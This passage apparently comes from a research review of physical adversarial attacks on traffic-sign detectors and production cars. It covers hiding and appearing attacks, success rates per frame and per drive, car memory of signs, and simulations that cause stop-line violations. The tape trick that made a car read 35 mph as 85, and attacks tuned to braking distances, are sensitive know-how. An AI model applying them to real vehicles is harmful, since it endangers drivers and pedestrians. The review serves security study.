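The attack was less effective outdoors and on the detector it was not computed for, and the stickers' effectiveness fell more than the poster's. These figures may still overstate the attack's success, because they count every frame without a detection as a success, including frames in which the detector would have missed an ordinary sign. The version of Faster R-CNN used in the tests also has a default confidence threshold of 80%, which makes a sign easier to hide.

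In *ShapeShifter*, Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018) attacked the Faster R-CNN detector, with full access to the model, using stop-sign posters with an altered red area and readable white letters. One poster was designed to be detected as a person, another as a sports ball, and a third as anything except a stop sign. They tested each poster in 15 indoor photos taken from 1.5 to 12 metres away. "Stop sign" was not the detector's most confident answer in 14 photos of the person poster, 14 of the sports-ball poster and 11 of the third. For less conspicuous versions of the posters, the counts were 2, 8 and 8.

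Chen and colleagues set up each conspicuous poster next to an ordinary stop sign in a car park and drove towards the pair from about 61 metres away, at 8 to 24 km/h. Faster R-CNN detected the ordinary sign in every frame. It recognised the "person" poster as a stop sign in 1 of 405 frames, and never recognised the other two as stop signs, in 445 and 367 frames. In most frames it detected nothing where the poster was. The test used a confidence threshold of 30% instead of the usual 50%, which makes a sign harder to hide.

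The detector recognized the ordinary sign, so poor video quality cannot explain its failure on the altered one. This makes ShapeShifter the most convincing of the early experiments, and it refutes the idea that a changing distance is enough to protect a detector. However, the 405 frames were recorded at 24 frames per second and cover only about 17 seconds of a single drive, so the number of frames overstates the amount of evidence.

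The posters' effect also depended heavily on the detector. Chen and colleagues ran seven other detectors on the 15 indoor photos. With the third poster, six of them found a stop sign in all 15 photos and the seventh found one in 12. The "person" poster fooled these detectors more often. Three of the seven found a stop sign in four photos or fewer, but another three found one in at least 13.

*ShapeShifter* and the work of Eykholt and colleagues concentrated on hiding or changing a real sign. Appearing attacks, which make a detector report a sign that isn't there, were less reliable at first. Eykholt and colleagues put several copies of a sticker on a cupboard and an office wall and filmed them from within 3 metres. In what they called preliminary results, YOLO v2 reported non-existent stop signs in 25% to 79% of frames, depending on the video. *Seeing isn't Believing* (2018) tested both hiding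 and appearing attacks on YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN, again counting the share of video frames in which the detector was wrong.

Some critics doubted that these attacks mattered in practice. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) points out that an attacker could cover a stop sign with a bag or knock it down, with far less effort and expertise. Signs also blow over in the wind, so a self-driving car has to cope with missing stop signs anyway. This argument is strong for conspicuous posters but weaker for alterations that drivers overlook, because nobody would report or repair those signs. The paper also questions the value of a network that resists small changes but reads ordinary signs less well, a criticism that applies directly to retraining on attacked images.

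### What happens on real road photographs

Printing and filming signs is slow, so the early studies used a handful of signs and places. Researchers who wanted to run more tests usually pasted patches into pictures digitally, often without matching the light or the angle of the sign. In *REAP*, Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022) tried to combine the scale of digital tests with the conditions of real roads.

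One benchmark contains 14,651 signs in 8,433 street photographs from the Mapillary Vistas collection. For each sign, researchers worked out how a flat patch would look from the camera's position, and adjusted the patch's brightness and contrast to match the sign. To check the method, they photographed 11 signs in four scenes, with and without a real patch. They then digitally added the patch to the pictures without one and compared these with the photographs of the real patch.

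Hingun and colleagues attacked three detectors with full access to each model: Faster R-CNN, the one-stage detector YOLOF, and DINO, a newer design. They computed one patch for each group of signs with the same shape and size, as an attacker might do to print many copies of one sticker. For comparison, they also tested standard drawings of signs pasted onto photographs without matching the lighting. The success rate is the share of signs found without a patch that the detector missed or assigned to the wrong group with the patch on.

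| Patch size | Signs | Faster R-CNN | YOLOF | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 × 25 cm | Drawn | 73.1% | 88.6% | 56.9% |
| 25 × 25 cm | Photographed | 39.2% | 38.9% | 28.0% |
| 25 × 50 cm | Drawn | 88.3% | 91.1% | 72.6% |
| 25 × 50 cm | Photographed | 56.1% | 52.8% | 38.4% |
| Two of 25 × 50 cm | Drawn | 99.6% | 100% | 96.4% |
| Two of 25 × 50 cm | Photographed | 82.0% | 86.1% | 83.5% |

Tests on drawn signs overstated the patches' effect in every case, by as much as 50 percentage points. They were also a poor guide to which signs were most vulnerable, because the groups of signs ranked differently in the tests on photographs. Lighting was the main reason for these differences, since a patch in the shade has less contrast than the file it was printed from. Without the adjustment for brightness and contrast, attack success rates on the photographs rose by 23 points for YOLOF and 14 for Faster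 R-CNN. The angle of the sign mattered less than the lighting.

Hingun and colleagues conclude that patches are less dangerous than earlier work suggested. This holds for the smallest patch, which measures 25 × 25 cm and covers about 9% of a stop sign 91 cm across. But the attack succeeded on more than four-fifths of the signs when it used two large patches, which together cover about 37% of the same stop sign. Several earlier studies used patches of roughly the larger size, which helps to explain their high success rates. So REAP's results conflict more with the digital tests on drawn signs than with the tests on printed posters.

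A second version of the benchmark distinguishes 100 types of sign instead of 11 groups. On this version, the smallest patch raised the share of signs that Faster R-CNN missed or misread from 4.3% to 15.4%, YOLOF from 18.5% to 33.7% and DINO from 14.1% to 32.0%. YOLOF failed on more signs without a patch than Faster R-CNN did with the smallest one, so the choice of detector could matter more to a driver than a small patch.

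They also trained a second set of detectors on patched images, with very good results in this benchmark. With the smallest patch, Faster R-CNN's failures dropped from 15.4% to 3.8%, and its clean mAP barely changed (72.9 before, 73.3 after). DINO's result looks suspicious, however, because after this training it failed on 9.4% of signs without a patch but only 1.8% of signs with one. Hingun and colleagues suspect that it had overfitted to some of the patches. If a network learns to treat a patch as a clue that a sign is present, its robust accuracy rises even though it hasn't become better at reading signs.

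REAP is still a digital test. It uses single photographs, so it can't measure how a patch performs as a car approaches the sign. Its success rates also depend on the attack methods available at the time. Adding random noise and colour changes while computing the patches made almost no difference, but a better method might succeed more often on the same photographs.

### Newer attacks

Later attacks mostly try to solve two problems with the early ones: people notice the alteration, and the pattern works on only one network. The first problem is worse on signs because added patterns stand out on their plain, uniform surfaces, as *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) notes.

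Light can change a sign's appearance without anyone touching it. *The Outline of Deception* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reviews attacks that imitate shadows, rust or snow, and others that use projectors, lasers or reflected light. Projected light works from a distance and leaves no trace once it is off, but it requires equipment and suitable lighting. Infrared light would be even harder to notice because people can't see it, while camera sensors respond to some infrared wavelengths unless a filter blocks them.

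If a detector misreads a sign under a shadow of a certain shape, a tree or a lamp post could cause the same failure by casting a similar shadow. Such a failure matters even if no attacker ever exploits it, and it is a more promising candidate for retraining than a printed pattern.

Another way to avoid drivers' attention is to move the pattern away from the symbol. Drivers look at the number or arrow in the middle of a sign, so Ji and colleagues confine the alteration to a strip along its edge and match it to the sign's colours and texture. They report a success rate of up to 90%, though the average may be considerably lower. They also photographed printed versions from several distances and angles. But they treat sign recognition as classification and tested four classifier architectures, so Lu and colleagues' earlier objection also applies here. A pattern that changes how a cropped sign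 is classified may not stop a detector from finding that sign in a street scene.

Image generators have mainly changed the appearing attack. Older methods adjust individual pixels, which tends to produce visible noise and patterns that fit one network too closely. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents DiffSign, an attack that instead steers a text-to-image model towards pictures that a detector classifies as a sign but people take for a logo or street art.

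The pictures must not look like stop signs to people, because a picture that does is just a counterfeit sign and doesn't reveal a weakness of the network. In a survey by Ma and colleagues, 68% of participants recognised pictures from an earlier attack with an image generator as traffic signs. DiffSign penalises features that make a picture recognisable as a sign and concentrates the search on the object instead of its background.

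Ma and colleagues report an average success rate of 83.3% in physical tests across different distances, angles, lighting and signs. Success depends on the image generator's training data. Without the additional style guidance, the attack succeeded 82.2% of the time for stop signs but only 14.6% for Chinese speed-limit signs, which were rare in that data. The researchers also tested whether the images transferred to seven recognition models and two brands of production car.

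A direct approach to the transfer problem is to compute the pattern on several detectors at once. Zhu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, do this with a method called AdvAD, which extends EOT's averaging from views to networks. The patch has to raise the loss for all the detectors together, and the method adjusts each detector's weight so that the easiest one to fool does not dominate the computation. The hope is that an unknown detector will share a weakness common to the known ones. Testing this requires a detector left out of the computation, since success on the detectors used to compute the patch would only be a white-box result.

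### From frames to a moving car

Most of these studies measure success per frame or per photo. The effect on a car depends on how it combines the frames. The next table applies two simple rules for combining them to three results for YOLO v2 and Faster R-CNN from Eykholt and colleagues. The calculations use 25 frames, about a second of video, and assume that the attack succeeds or fails in each one independently.

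| Test result | Success per frame | Attack succeeds if one detection is enough for the car | Attack succeeds if the car needs a majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2, stickers, indoors | 85.0% | 1.7% | over 99.9% |
| YOLO v2, stickers, outdoors | 63.5% | 0.001% | 92% |
| Faster R-CNN, poster, outdoors | 40.2% | under 0.001% | 16% |

The choice of rule determines whether the same stickers are almost harmless or almost certain to work. Majority voting, which Lu and colleagues expected to protect the car, would help the attacker whenever the stickers work in more than half of the frames. Real frames aren't independent, since neighbouring frames look alike and tend to fail together. A long run of misses is therefore much more likely than the table suggests, and nobody can calculate the success rate per drive from the success rate per frame alone.

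The distance at which the misses occur also matters. Eykholt and colleagues filmed only the last 9 metres before the sign. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers this distance in about 0.7 seconds and could not stop within it even with hard braking. It therefore has to detect the stop sign earlier, when the sign is smaller in the picture and the details of a sticker are harder to make out. Eykholt and colleagues observed that their patterns failed when distance or poor light hid the details. At long range, a sticker may be too blurred to work, although the sign may also be too small for the detector to find.

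The experiments are also limited because most of the networks tested are public research models. Several were trained on COCO, and Chen and colleagues doubt that a safety-critical system would use a detector that also detects sports balls. A carmaker's own model has different training images and probably a different architecture, so the results that matter most are those on transfer, where an attack made for one model is tried on another. These results vary widely. Stickers hid a stop sign from Faster R-CNN in 18.9% of outdoor frames, while posters worked on some detectors and failed completely on others.

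## Tests on production cars

Wang and colleagues tried three published hiding attacks on four car models from 2023 and 2024 to test how often transfer attacks succeed on real cars. The car failed to show the sign in only 2 of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack.

### Four cars and three hiding attacks

Wang and colleagues borrowed or rented four cars, which they call C1 to C4. The cars are four of these five models: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. The researchers do not reveal which model they left out, to keep the manufacturers anonymous. They had five functions to attack, because C1 recognises stop signs but not speed limits, C3 and C4 recognise speed limits but not stop signs, and C2 recognises both.

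Wang and colleagues chose three hiding attacks that had already worked, in physical tests, on detectors other than the ones they were computed for. RP2 is the attack that Eykholt and colleagues adapted to detectors. SIB comes from *Seeing isn't Believing*, and FTE from *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* by Jia, Lu and colleagues (2022). None of the three groups had published its code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks with advice from the original researchers. They then tested the copies on the same kind of detector and at the same distances as in the original papers. RP2 succeeded 60.5% of the time (63.5% in the original), SIB 84.5% (60.5%) and FTE 98.7% (98.8%). Poor copying is therefore unlikely to explain attack failures on the cars.

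The researchers computed each attack on both YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, once for a stop sign and once for a 25 mph (40 km/h) speed-limit sign. Five functions, three attacks and two surrogate models made 30 combinations, and the researchers repeated each one three times. They put up the signs on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. Each car started about 50 metres away, too far to detect even an ordinary sign, and drove past at 5 mph (8 km/h).

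An attack counted as successful if the car did not display a stop sign before passing it, or a speed-limit sign when passing it. The table combines the results for the two surrogate models, so each attack has six runs per function.

| Car and sign | Ordinary sign shown | RP2 succeeded | SIB succeeded | FTE succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1, stop | 3 of 3 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| C2, stop | 3 of 3 | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
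| C2, speed limit | 3 of 3 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| C3, speed limit | 3 of 3 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| C4, speed limit | 3 of 3 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

All six successes were on C2's stop-sign function. RP2 succeeded in every run when computed on Faster R-CNN, and SIB in every run when computed on YOLOv5, but neither succeeded when computed on the other model. Map data cannot explain why the attacks failed on the other functions tested, because no map contains a temporary sign on a car park roof.

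Overall, the attacks succeeded in 6 of 90 runs, or 6.67%. In the original papers, they had succeeded 51.6% of the time on average when transferred to other detectors. However, that average was based on frames in which a research model failed, while Wang and colleagues counted drives on which the car showed no sign.

An attack's success on other research models was a poor guide to its success on a car. FTE had by far the highest transfer rate in the original papers, 89.8%, but never worked on any of the four cars. RP2 had the lowest, 18.9%, but worked every time on C2 with the right surrogate.

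Three runs per combination are too few to estimate an attack's success rate precisely. A combination with no successes could still have a true success rate of up to about 63%, because an attack with that rate fails three times in a row about 5% of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). By the same calculation, three successes out of three are compatible with a true rate as low as 37%.

Pooling the runs narrows this range. None of the 54 runs with speed-limit signs succeeded, so the upper limit on the average success rate over these 18 combinations is about 5%. For C1, with 18 runs, the limit is about 15%. Both limits assume independent runs, but the researchers used the same print in similar light each time. Wang and colleagues considered doing more runs, but 30 per combination would have taken at least ten hours per car, and the light would have changed too much.

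They also estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the TSR systems sold in the United States in 2023. The estimate is generous because it counts all cars sold by the five brands, one of which they did not test, and assumes that one model represents its whole brand.

### How a car remembers a sign

Wang and colleagues suspected that the low success rate was related to what the cars do after detecting a sign. To test this, they parked each car, showed it a sign at the roadside for one or three seconds, and then hid the sign. They waited 20, 40 or 60 seconds before driving past the spot where the sign had been. A car that had stored a speed limit would display it when it passed this spot, while a car that had stored a stop sign would keep displaying it until it passed.

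C2, C3 and C4 still retained the sign after 60 seconds, far longer than ordinary tracking could retain it, and dropped it only after passing its position. C1 never retained the sign through even the shortest wait.

This spatial memorization makes hiding attacks harder, because hiding a sign is useless once the car has detected it for long enough to memorize it, at any point on the approach. The car will also remember a false sign that it has detected only briefly, which makes appearing attacks easier. In the experiment, one second was long enough. The researchers did not test shorter displays, so the cars may need much less time.

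### From success per frame to success per drive

To estimate the effect of memory without needing a car for every test, Wang and colleagues divide the approach to a sign into segments. Let d be the distance from which the detector normally finds the sign, v the speed of the car, and t the shortest time it takes to memorise a sign. The car travels v × t in this time, so the number of memory segments is

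m = d / (v × t)

Let f<sub>j</sub> be the attack's success rate in segment j. A hiding attack has to succeed in every segment, so its success rate per drive is the product

SysHA = f<sub>1</sub> × f<sub>2</sub> × … × f<sub>m</sub>

An appearing attack fails only if it fails in every segment. Its success rate per drive is

SysAA = 1 − (1 − f<sub>1</sub>) × (1 − f<sub>2</sub>) × … × (1 − f<sub>m</sub>)

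With five segments and an 80% success rate in each, a hiding attack succeeds on about 33% of drives (0.8⁵) and an appearing attack on over 99.9% (1 − 0.2⁵). If both attacks have the same per-segment success rates, SysAA can never be lower than SysHA, because an attack that succeeds in every segment also succeeds in at least one.

An average over frames can hide this difference. In an example from Wang and colleagues, an attack always fails in one half of the approach and always succeeds in the other. Its average success rate is 50%, but on a car with this kind of memory, a hiding attack would never succeed and an appearing attack always would.

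Under these formulas, the benefit of retraining also depends on the type of attack. Suppose retraining lowers an attack's success rate from 80% to 50% in each of the five segments. A hiding attack would then succeed on 3% of drives instead of 33%, but an appearing attack would still succeed on 97%. A moderate rise in robust accuracy could therefore stop most hiding attacks on such a car while making almost no difference to appearing attacks.

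Researchers usually measure success over fixed distance ranges, not memory segments. If there are n equal ranges, each contains m/n segments, so Wang and colleagues raise the success rate in each range to the power m/n and multiply the results. They applied this to the three hiding attacks, using printed stop signs outdoors and the detectors to which the original attacks had full access: YOLOv2 for RP2, YOLOv3 for SIB and YOLOv5 for FTE. SysHA in the last row is averaged over speeds of 25, 30 and 35 mph (40 to 56 km/h) and memorising times from 0.05 to 1 second.

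| Distance from the sign | RP2 | SIB | FTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 m | 41.8% | 84.6% | 88.9% |
| 5–10 m | 10.0% | 56.6% | 57.1% |
| 10–15 m | 23.8% | 82.0% | 13.6% |
| 15–20 m | 65.4% | 99.2% | 3.1% |
| 20–25 m | 99.9% | 100% | 47.8% |
| 25–30 m | 100% | 100% | 74.5% |
| Average per frame | 56.8% | 87.1% | 47.5% |
| Per drive (SysHA) | 6.6% | 45.1% | 5.2% |

RP2 and FTE look moderately effective per frame but almost useless per drive, because each has a range of distances at which the detector nearly always finds the sign. This range is 5 to 10 metres for RP2 and 15 to 20 metres for FTE.

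SysHA can understate the danger of attacks on stop signs because it counts a drive as a failed attack if the car memorises the sign at any point before passing it. RP2, for example, hid the stop sign in almost every frame beyond 20 metres, which could leave a car too little room to stop. Late detection matters much less for speed limits because the new limit applies only from the sign onwards.

SysHA also depends heavily on the memorising time, which nobody outside the manufacturers knows. At 35 mph, the formula gives SIB a success rate of about 74% if the car needs one second to memorise the sign, but about 5% if it needs a tenth of a second. The 45.1% in the table is an average over a wide range of possible cars, and the rate for any particular car could be far from it.

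### Does memory explain the low success rate?

Wang and colleagues also printed the attacks and tested them on six other detectors. Success averaged 39.1% per frame and 12.6% per drive. They see the similarity between the per-drive rate and the 6.67% on real cars as evidence that memory may be a major reason for the low success rate there.

The comparison is weak because the 12.6% assumes speeds of 25 to 35 mph and the cars drove at 5 mph. At 35 mph, a car covers the last 30 metres in about two seconds. At 5 mph, it takes over 13 seconds and has many more chances to memorise the sign. For an attack with 80% success per segment and a memorising time of one second, SysHA is about 65% at 35 mph and 5% at 5 mph. If the formula is right, the test made hiding attacks much harder than they would be on a road, and some of the failures may be due to the low speed.

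Memory cannot explain the differences between the cars either. C2 remembers stop signs and was the only car that the attacks fooled. C1 does not remember them for long, yet the attacks failed in all 18 runs on it. If memory had decided the outcome, C1 should have been easier to fool. C1 may still remember signs for less than 20 seconds, the shortest wait in the memory test, but that would at most make it as hard to fool as C2.

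The attack succeeded on C2 despite the car's memory, so the pattern must have hidden the stop sign almost continuously. According to the formula, even a success rate of 37% per drive, the lowest compatible with three successes in three runs, would require a success rate of about 93% in each of 13 segments. RP2 and SIB had success rates below 50% on other research models, so C2's stop-sign detector was probably much more vulnerable to these patterns than those models were.

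Wang and colleagues could not determine why. They suggest that the manufacturer may have tried to avoid false alarms, or that cars lag behind research models because of long development cycles. A strict confidence threshold would reduce false alarms but make signs easier to hide. Without access to the software, outsiders can't tell whether the threshold, the training images or the network was responsible.

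The product formula also treats the segments as independent, although an attack that works in one segment is more likely to work in the next. In the extreme case, an attack with 80% success per segment would work in all five segments on 80% of drives and in none on the rest. SysHA and SysAA should then both be 80%, instead of the formula's 33% and over 99.9%. The formula therefore tends to underestimate the success of hiding attacks and overestimate that of appearing attacks. On the cars, each combination either succeeded every time or never did, which would also fit an attack that works or fails for the whole drive.

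The formula also simplifies by treating the success rate per frame as the chance that the car fails to memorise the sign during a whole segment. If a car has to detect a sign in every frame for one second, or 20 frames with the 20 Hz camera that Wang and colleagues assume, an attack that hides the sign in 80% of frames would almost certainly prevent the car from memorising it. The result is different if the car tolerates gaps or needs only a single detection.

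Memory probably protects cars against many hiding attacks, because a pattern that works poorly at some distances gives the car time to store the sign. It is unclear how much of the low success rate this explains. A direct test would compare the same car with its memory switched on and off, which only a manufacturer could easily do.

### Misread and hidden speed limits

Some earlier tests on cars had much higher success rates, partly because the researchers chose their signs or counted successes differently. A team at Harman, which supplies electronics to carmakers, describes one such test in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*. They altered speed-limit signs so that a classifier would read a different limit. Before printing anything, they showed about 1,500 altered signs on a television, photographed them from different angles at distances of 7 to 15 metres, and ran the photos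 through a second classifier. About 100 signs fooled it in more than 90% of the views in which it could read the ordinary sign. The researchers picked a small set of these by hand and printed them at full size.

The researchers then drove a production car around a test track in the Negev desert for several laps, at 30 to 70 km/h, and read the recognised signs from the car's internal data network. About 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, and they did so on almost every lap. Some made the car report the false limit that the researchers intended. Others froze the recognition system for about a minute, which the researchers also counted as a success. If the car showed nothing, they counted the attack as a failure, because they considered ignoring an altered sign a reasonable response.

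Wang and colleagues would have counted that last outcome as a success for the attacker, so the 40% might have been higher under their rule. But the 40% applies to a single car and to signs that had already passed a strict selection. A determined attacker with access to the same car model would make a similar selection, trying many patterns and using only those that work, so a low average success rate across published attacks offers little protection. Wang and colleagues tried only six patterns for each type of sign and still found two that worked every time on C2.

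In 2020, the security company McAfee reported tests on two 2016 Teslas, a Model S and a Model X, with a camera system from Mobileye. Stickers developed in the laboratory made the system read a 35 mph (56 km/h) sign as 85 mph (137 km/h), a result McAfee described as highly reproducible. A strip of tape stuck horizontally across the middle of the "3" also worked (Beene, 2020, *The score was Tesla 0, electrical tape 1 in an automated driving test*). The cruise control then accelerated the car (CBS News, *Tesla tricked into speeding by researchers using electrical tape*).

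A person can apply the tape without computing anything, and a streak of dirt in the same place might conceivably have the same effect. The taped sign, like a misleading shadow, is therefore a better candidate for retraining than a computed pattern.

The tape trick failed on newer Model S and Model X cars, according to ITPro's *McAfee researchers trick Tesla autopilot with a strip of tape*. Tesla had stopped using Mobileye's cameras by then, so the newer cars had a different recognition system rather than an updated version of the old one. The trick's failure on them is therefore no evidence that retraining fixed the problem.

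The FTE attack had also fooled a car before Wang and colleagues tested it. Jia and colleagues altered a 40 km/h sign using a YOLOv5 detector they had trained on Chinese road images. They filmed the altered signs from a car moving at 20 to 30 km/h and ran the same detector on the video. The hiding attack succeeded in 96.5% of 824 frames. A misclassification attack meant to make the detector report any wrong sign succeeded in 90.5% of 525 frames, and one meant to make it report "60 km/h" succeeded in 92.9% of 645. The appearing attack, meant to make the detector report a 5 km/h sign, succeeded in only 60.5% of 630.

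To test whether these white-box attacks transfer, Jia and colleagues drove a new car of an undisclosed model past two altered signs, one designed to go undetected and the other to be mistaken for any other sign. The car displayed "40" for the ordinary 40 km/h sign but not for either altered sign. The researchers judged success only by the missing "40", so the test can't establish whether the car misread the second sign or failed to detect it.

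The original researchers confirmed to Wang and colleagues that they had tried each attack on the car only once. One success in one trial is compatible with a true success rate as low as 5%, so it shows that the attack can work on that car but gives almost no information about how often. The failure of FTE on C2, C3 and C4 doesn't contradict that success, because the cars, the signs and probably the software were different.

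### False signs on real cars

Wang and colleagues tested only hiding attacks on production cars, although their own formulas predict that appearing attacks are the greater threat. They compared the hiding and appearing versions of SIB on research models. When the attacker had full access to the detector, the hiding version succeeded about three times as often per frame, but the appearing version succeeded in more drives (87.6%, against 45.1% for hiding). On detectors for which SIB had not been computed, the appearing version succeeded in 64.2% of drives and the hiding version in 12.4%.

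Because of memory, appearing attacks may not even need to be sophisticated. The SIB paper proposed a nested pattern, with a small false sign inside a larger one, so that the attack would work both close up and from far away. When Wang and colleagues added this design to RP2's appearing attack, average success per frame rose from less than 70% to more than 80%, but the calculated success per drive rose only from 98.2% to 100%.

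There is less evidence from actual cars. In 2024, Sato, Yue and colleagues tested an appearing attack on a single Tesla model, using images from a text-to-image model. Wang and colleagues report that this test, too, consisted of one attempt per attack.

Ma and colleagues tested DiffSign, their own attack, which uses an image generator, more thoroughly in 2025. They printed the images as 60 by 60 cm posters and drove two production cars from different brands past them on a sunny afternoon. The posters were meant to make the cars report a 5 km/h limit or, on one of the cars, a "Children Crossing" sign. The researchers placed the posters directly ahead or to the side and made ten runs for each scenario. After each run, they moved the car away and made sure it had cleared its memory. A passenger in the back watched the displays and noted whether the false sign appeared.

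The attack succeeded in 97% of runs, which is much stronger evidence than a single attempt. Even ten successes in ten runs would suggest a true rate of at least 74%. The result also shows that keeping a carmaker's software secret offers no general protection against transfer attacks. But Ma and colleagues don't give separate results for each car and sign, and they acknowledge that two systems and two types of sign may not be representative. They also report no runs on the cars with a harmless poster of similar shape and colour, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from the computed pattern and how much any similar picture would have produced.

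In Ma and colleagues' survey of 121 people, 21% thought DiffSign's image contained a real stop sign, compared with 90% for an ordinary stop sign. Only 41% thought the image was likely to appear in daily life, so a poster of it might seem odd to many drivers even if they did not mistake it for a sign.

Ma and colleagues' results fit the prediction that memory helps appearing attacks. In their outdoor tests with YOLOv5, the false stop sign worked in only 47.8% of frames at night, but they argue that a car with spatial memorization would still report it on every drive. They did not test this on a car at night. They also did not try hiding attacks on their two cars, so the difference between their 97% and Wang and colleagues' 6.67% may be due to the type of attack, the quality of the patterns or the choice of cars.

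## Simulated driving: from a misread sign to a driving error

Making a car cross a stop line, hit something or brake without reason on a public road would endanger people, so researchers mostly look for such driving errors in simulators.

### Closed-loop simulation

In a closed-loop simulation, unlike in a test on recorded video, a detector's output affects the frames that follow. The simulator renders the camera view, the driving software turns this view into steering and braking commands, a model of the vehicle calculates where the commands take the car, and the simulator renders the next view from there. If the software fails to detect a stop sign, the car keeps its speed, which leaves fewer frames in which to detect the sign. Researchers can therefore count stop-line violations and collisions as well as missed detections.

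Boloor, Garimella and colleagues (2019), in *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models*, criticised earlier attacks for measuring only wrong predictions on still images or a fixed set of views. In the driving simulator CARLA, they painted black lines on the road that made cars leave their lane or crash. The cars used end-to-end models, networks that turn the camera image directly into steering. Right turns were the easiest to disrupt and driving straight ahead the hardest. Each run took 20 to 40 seconds, so an attacker can try far fewer patterns in simulated driving than on still images. The lines looked much like skid marks, which suggests that real skid marks might cause similar failures without any attacker.

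### Hidden stop signs and the braking distance

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested whether hiding a stop sign from a car's detector makes the car run it. They tested five combinations of three hiding attacks (RP2, SIB and FTE) and four detectors. Wang, Xie and colleagues later tried the same three attacks on production cars.

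A detector may respond differently to a rendered sign than to a real one, so the researchers measured detection outdoors. They printed the altered signs, filmed them from the driving lane at distances from 45 down to 4 metres, and calculated how often each detector found the sign in each of nine distance ranges. In the simulator, they randomly deleted correct stop-sign detections to match the measured detection rates. The rest of the software came from existing driving systems or standard methods, including a tracker and a path planner from Baidu Apollo.

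The attacks hid the sign in 5.2% to 71.2% of frames, depending on the pairing. The car made ten runs with each pairing at 25, 30 and 35 mph (40, 48 and 56 km/h) and never crossed the stop line.

The highest figure, for RP2 on YOLOv2, greatly overstates the effect of the stickers. Beyond 20 metres, YOLOv2 never detected an ordinary stop sign either. Between 10 and 20 metres, it detected the altered sign slightly more often than the ordinary one. The stickers therefore hid the sign only in the last 10 metres, about the distance the car needs to stop from 25 mph. The later study of production cars reports the same RP2 measurements, so its near-perfect hiding beyond 20 metres also reflects the detector's short range.

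For the other attacks, tracking and braking distance explain most of the result. With Apollo's settings, the tracker accepts a sign after four detections in a row and drops it only after six misses in a row. From 30 mph, the car needs about 15 metres to stop. Between 20 and 15 metres, YOLOv3 still detected the sign altered by SIB in 90.4% of frames. If misses are independent, the chance of missing the sign in six given frames in a row is less than one in a million. Misses further away don't cause a violation as long as the car detects the sign in time. Once the car is within its braking distance, new detections come too late to prevent a violation.

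Wang, Luo and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to exploit this, calling the new method SysAdv. It changes the expectation over transformation by concentrating on distances between the point where the detector can first find an ordinary sign and the point where the car must start braking. It also samples the sign's sizes as a moving camera would record them.

Earlier attacks sampled all sign sizes equally often. A sign that is 25 pixels wide at 40 metres is 50 pixels wide at 20 metres and 100 at 10 metres. At constant speed, two-thirds of the frames between 40 and 10 metres show it at 25 to 50 pixels, but uniform sampling gives these sizes only one-third of the weight. In general, the number of frames at size s is proportional to 1/s², so small signs should get much more weight than uniform sampling gives them.

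The table gives the share of frames in which the attack hid the sign within the critical range, and the share of runs in which the redesigned attack made the car cross the stop line. The original attacks caused no violations in these cases.

| Attack and detector | Hidden, original | Hidden, redesigned | Violations at 25 mph | At 30 mph | At 35 mph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLOv2 | 33.1% | 84.6% | 100% | – | – |
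| FTE, YOLOv3 | 33.8% | 65.6% | 40% | 100% | – |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 26.6% | 57.4% | 10% | 80% | 100% |

The 10% required an extra term that made the pattern smoother. The dashes mark speeds the researchers left out because the car did not always stop for an ordinary sign. However, their first set of results lists no violations with ordinary signs at any speed.

Violations averaged 20% with the new size distribution alone, 28% with the new distance range alone and about 70% with both. Over the whole approach, however, the share of frames in which FTE hid the sign from YOLOv5 rose only from 41.0% to 62.3%. Similarly, retraining that restores a few detections just before the braking point may prevent more violations than retraining that restores many at close range.

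Whether the original attacks fail also depends on the car's brakes and tracker. Wang, Luo and colleagues varied both in a test with FTE on YOLOv5 at 35 mph. With hard braking (6 m/s²), the original attack caused no violations under any of three tracker settings. With gentler braking (3.4 m/s²), it caused violations in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and in 50% with those of Autoware, another driving system. Gentler braking lengthens the stopping distance from about 20 to 36 metres, so the car has to detect the sign from further away, where the attack works better. The redesigned attack succeeded in about 98% of runs across all the settings.

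The simulation probably underestimates the effect of moderately effective attacks because it deletes each detection independently. Real misses cluster, which makes the tracker more likely to drop the sign. However, the attacks were all white-box, meaning they relied on knowledge of the model's internals, so the results may overstate what an attacker without that knowledge could do.

### False stop signs on clothing

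Tracking and timing can also prevent false detections from causing driving errors. In *Dynamic Deception*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) replaced the stop sign at a junction in CARLA with pedestrians. Their T-shirts showed a picture of a red camellia, altered so that YOLOv5 would detect it as a stop sign. On YOLOv5 itself, the altered picture succeeded in 32.6% of tests and the unaltered one in 0.7%.

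The car used SimLingo, a driving model that generates a text description of the scene before it acts. The researchers chose it because, of 27 available driving programs, only SimLingo stopped for stop signs and kept going when there were none. They used this text to identify false detections and counted a stop only if the text included a report of a stop sign at that moment.

Each cell below gives the average number of stop-sign reports per run, followed by the number of runs out of ten in which the car stopped.

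| Pedestrians | Ordinary clothes | Plain flower | Altered flower |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, standing | 10.1 / 0 | 19.2 / 0 | 18.2 / 0 |
| One, walking | 7.0 / 0 | 14.4 / 0 | 11.4 / 0 |
| Two, standing | 21.8 / 0 | 26.3 / 0 | 25.8 / 0 |
| Two, walking | 13.0 / 1 | 23.0 / 3 | 22.3 / 5 |

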